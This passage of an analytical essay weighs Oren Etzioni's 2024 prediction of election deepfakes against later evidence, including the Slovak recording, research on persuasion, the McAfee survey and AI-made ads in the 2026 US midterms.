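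A video's purpose could also change as people shared it. Kohls posted his video as a labelled joke, and Musk shared it without the label. Paul shared the Singh video partly because she thought it had "creativity for sure".

TrueMedia.org's selection probably makes political deepfakes look more sinister than they usually were. Tuquero reports that satire was the most common purpose in the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, followed by harm to someone's reputation and then entertainment. That database also depends on which cases people noticed and reported, but its compilers, unlike TrueMedia.org, had no detector to promote.

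## Did deepfakes affect voters as much as Etzioni had feared?

Deepfakes probably affected voters less than Etzioni had feared, and he came to agree. Researchers have not shown that deepfakes decided any election in 2024. It is much harder to show that they had no effect at all, because hardly anyone outside the social media companies can tell which voters saw a fake, let alone whether it changed their minds.

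### Views instead of numbers

By October 2024 Etzioni no longer expected a tsunami of deepfakes, but he still thought they were dangerous, and he wanted people to count views instead of fakes. In a conversation that Madrona published, he cited the Harris parody shared by Elon Musk, which Etzioni said had tens of millions of views. One clip with that audience could matter more than thousands that nobody watched. This point is sensible, but it would have been more convincing as part of his original forecast.

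He did not think most viewers had taken the clip for real, though he was sure some had. But he asked whether it had damaged Harris's "brand", since so much of an election is "a kind of branding exercise". He made the same point about fake pictures of Harris with communist symbols and of Donald Trump with teenage girls on Jeffrey Epstein's plane. If he was right, a fake could do harm even when everyone knew it was fake, and a detector would be of little use because viewers would learn nothing new from its red label.

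Etzioni also warned his audience of founders and investors not to judge by what they had seen. Many fakes were in Russian or Persian, and some that looked absurd to Americans might convince people elsewhere. He said that people "who aren't us" had viewed such items billions of times.

He gave no source for that figure, which included fakes about the Middle East and Ukraine that had little to do with any election. TrueMedia.org's own records showed what users had submitted and how the detectors had scored it, but not how many voters had seen an item, whether they had believed it or how they had voted. To find an effect on votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who did not.

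Etzioni had little faith in social science, which he called "even harder to believe in after it's done", but only social science could show that his argument about brands was right.

### After the vote

The last-minute attack that worried Etzioni most did not come. Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert, had also feared one. He described to Michigan Public (2024) a "nightmare situation" in which a bombshell image, video or recording appeared just before, on or just after election day. The Northwestern researchers' breakdown by party showed no deepfakes for the final week.

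After the election, Etzioni told Business Insider that the problem "wasn't nearly as bad as we thought". In January 2025 he told GeekWire that there had been "plenty of deepfakes, but not quite at the level that we expected", and accepted that he had been wrong. He explained that people who want to lie about politics do not need AI, and that realistic video was still hard to make.

There is good evidence that people could spread election falsehoods without AI. PolitiFact found that viral falsehoods about vote counting, mail-in ballots and voting machines played "a starring role" around election day. The News Literacy Project, an American educational nonprofit, documented nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential election and linked only 6% to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024), which draws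 on a Financial Times report.

The explanation about video is harder to reconcile with what Etzioni had said before. He had founded TrueMedia.org on the premise that the cost of forgery had fallen sharply, and in October he was still saying that people could make fake videos and audio "for just a few dollars or even for free". Most likely, fake images and voices were easy to make in 2024 (the fake Biden robocall cost $1), but fake video that survived a close look was hard to make.

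His explanations also lead to different expectations about later elections. If forgers held back because realistic video was hard to make, deepfakes should multiply as the tools improve, but if lies work just as well without AI, better tools should affect voters much less.

Etzioni expected worse to come. He told GeekWire that society was "not prepared for a large-scale, concerted, generative AI attack", and that the absence of one in 2024 did not mean it wasn't coming. In October he had more bluntly predicted "a major impact" sooner or later, but he gave no date, so no election could prove him wrong.

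### The Slovak recording

Etzioni's best example of a deepfake that had already mattered was the recording from Slovakia's 2023 election. He called it "very effective election interference" and "arguably one of the key factors" in pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka's loss to the pro-Russian Robert Fico. He left open whether it "fully drove the outcome".

The recording, in which Šimečka seemed to discuss election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová, circulated on social networks and in chain emails two days before the vote. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that tens of thousands of people heard it. Both speakers quickly denied that it was real, but the timing was nearly ideal for a forger because Slovak law prohibits the media from discussing election developments just before a vote.

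The belief that the recording swung the election rests largely on Šimečka's lead in the polls, including the exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support. Exit polls are also taken after people vote, so they would already include any votes the recording had changed. A gap between the exit polls and the result therefore points to a polling error, not to an effect of the recording.

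De Nadal and Jančárik put more weight on years of pro-Russian propaganda, old cultural ties to Russia, weariness with the war in Ukraine and a collapse of trust at home. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Many people were ready to believe a recording about vote-rigging, but many of them may have already preferred Fico.

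According to the article, the recording may have done harm. It seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels, whose audiences researchers have trouble measuring. Several prominent politicians also shared it, although Fico himself kept quiet.

Another paper, *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, agrees with Etzioni and goes further, arguing that the fake played a key role by mobilising disenchanted voters. This is plausible, because a fake could win votes that way without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates. But the paper describes its analysis as "speculative and hypothetical" for lack of data. Slovakia is a clear case of attempted interference, but nobody has shown that the attempt worked.

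### What other researchers found

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. Campaigns or their supporters were behind 22 of the 78 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently wanted only to improve their materials.

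For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite counts in which cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by seven to one in the News Literacy Project's American collection and by more than 20 to one in Bangladesh.

The two were judging their own forecast, since they had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. They acknowledge that WIRED's list may have many gaps. Their argument about cost is also stronger for a single fake than for mass production. Even at $100 each, human voiceovers for the 9,784 TikTok videos that NewsGuard counted would have cost nearly $1 million.

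Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute studied more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and identified AI interference in 19, according to Government Technology. They found no clear sign that candidates had done significantly better or worse than the polls suggested. Comparing results with polls is a crude test because polls are often wrong by a few points, which could hide a small effect, and a fake that spread early enough would have influenced the polls too. The institute also found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during the British, French and EU elections of summer 2024, according to PetaPixel. PetaPixel also cites another study, in which only one Briton in 20 recognised any of the most widely shared political deepfakes around the election.

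Sam Stockwell, a researcher at the institute, concluded that there was "a lack of evidence" that AI had "measurably affected any election results" that year. But Tech Brew (2024) also cites David Evan Harris of Berkeley, who thinks the full story may never be known unless governments make the platforms cooperate.

### Why voters are hard to move

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews the evidence on generative AI and elections and concludes that people have overestimated the technology's influence. Much of its case comes from older research on persuasion, which is useful here because it studied voters rather than fakes.

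One analysis pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. In a third study, removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election made no detectable difference to turnout, polarisation or how favourably people saw the candidates.

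The result on favourability is the most relevant to Etzioni's argument about brands. If weeks of professional attack ads do not measurably change how people see a candidate, a picture of Harris with a hammer and sickle seems unlikely to. Simon and Altay also point out that cartoons and posters have long served the same purpose.

None of these experiments tested a deepfake, though. Viewers know that an ad is meant to win their vote, whereas someone who believes a fake recording thinks they have learned a fact about the candidate. An average effect of zero across ordinary campaigns is also weak evidence about a single shocking fake released the night before a close vote. The research makes Etzioni's everyday worry about damaged brands look weak, but it is weaker evidence against his worry about the last 48 hours.

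Some observers think that fakes strengthened partisan feeling rather than changing minds. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, and who may share it knowing that it is false. Simon and Altay describe an experiment that fits this view, in which repeated exposure to false statements by Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. However, removing ads in 2020 did not reduce polarisation. The idea is reasonable, but this evidence concerns false statements and ads, not the deepfakes of 2024.

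Deepfakes could also do harm that a count of fakes would not measure, by making people doubt what is real. PetaPixel reports that social media users were more likely to mistake real photographs for AI than the reverse. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay cite, people who saw deepfakes then found all kinds of media less credible, even after learning the deepfakes were fake. Neither finding shows that voters stopped believing reliable news, and Simon and Altay expect people to rely more on sources they trust instead.

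### The McAfee survey

The results of a survey by the security software company McAfee were much more alarming. Of the people who said they had seen a political deepfake, 48% reported that it had influenced them to some degree. If nearly half of them had really changed their votes, deepfakes would have been far more powerful than any of the advertising in those experiments.

However, "some influence" need not mean a changed vote. A Trump supporter who saw a fake of Harris and felt even surer about Trump could honestly say yes, and so could someone who thought less of whoever had shared it. Simon and Altay note that studies that ask people how persuasive they find a message report much larger effects than studies that measure whether opinions changed. One reason is that people rate messages they already agree with as more persuasive.

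The survey also relies on people recognising deepfakes. Some will have called an ordinary edited clip a deepfake. Others will have believed a deepfake and so not reported it, which means the survey could miss the voters Etzioni was worried about. McAfee also has a commercial interest in public concern about digital threats. The figure may still be accurate, but self-reports collected by such a company are weak evidence against experiments that measured changes in opinion and behaviour.

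### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI much more in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million in spending. By 4 September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million in spending, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Republican candidates or groups supporting them sponsored 80% of the ads, and 69% had no disclaimer about AI. The count had passed 220 by mid-October, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). The project considers its totals too low, but they include ads that used AI for visuals without faking anyone's words or actions.

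In one of these ads, a realistic AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, recited social media posts he had written years earlier. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm made the ad and labeled it "AI-generated" on screen. Better tools were probably not the only reason for such ads. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had helped normalize it. Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere. Javaid (2026) states her conclusion in her title, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The results can't prove that the ads had no effect, since Talarico might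 have won by more without the fakes, but they don't support the idea that realistic video wins elections.

These ads were not the attack that Etzioni had warned of, either. Even when the sponsors did not disclose their use of AI, the Wesleyan researchers could tell which side had paid, and the candidates could respond. In October 2026, OpenAI did report a covert operation, in which Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the operation, which involved written articles, not a wave of deepfakes aimed at American voters.

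Etzioni's complaint about preparedness has proved more accurate than his forecast. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a meeting of researchers just before the midterms at which Linzer said there was a sizeable communication gap between AI companies and election officials. There was still no federal law on the use of AI in elections, and another speaker advised state and local governments to make their own rules.
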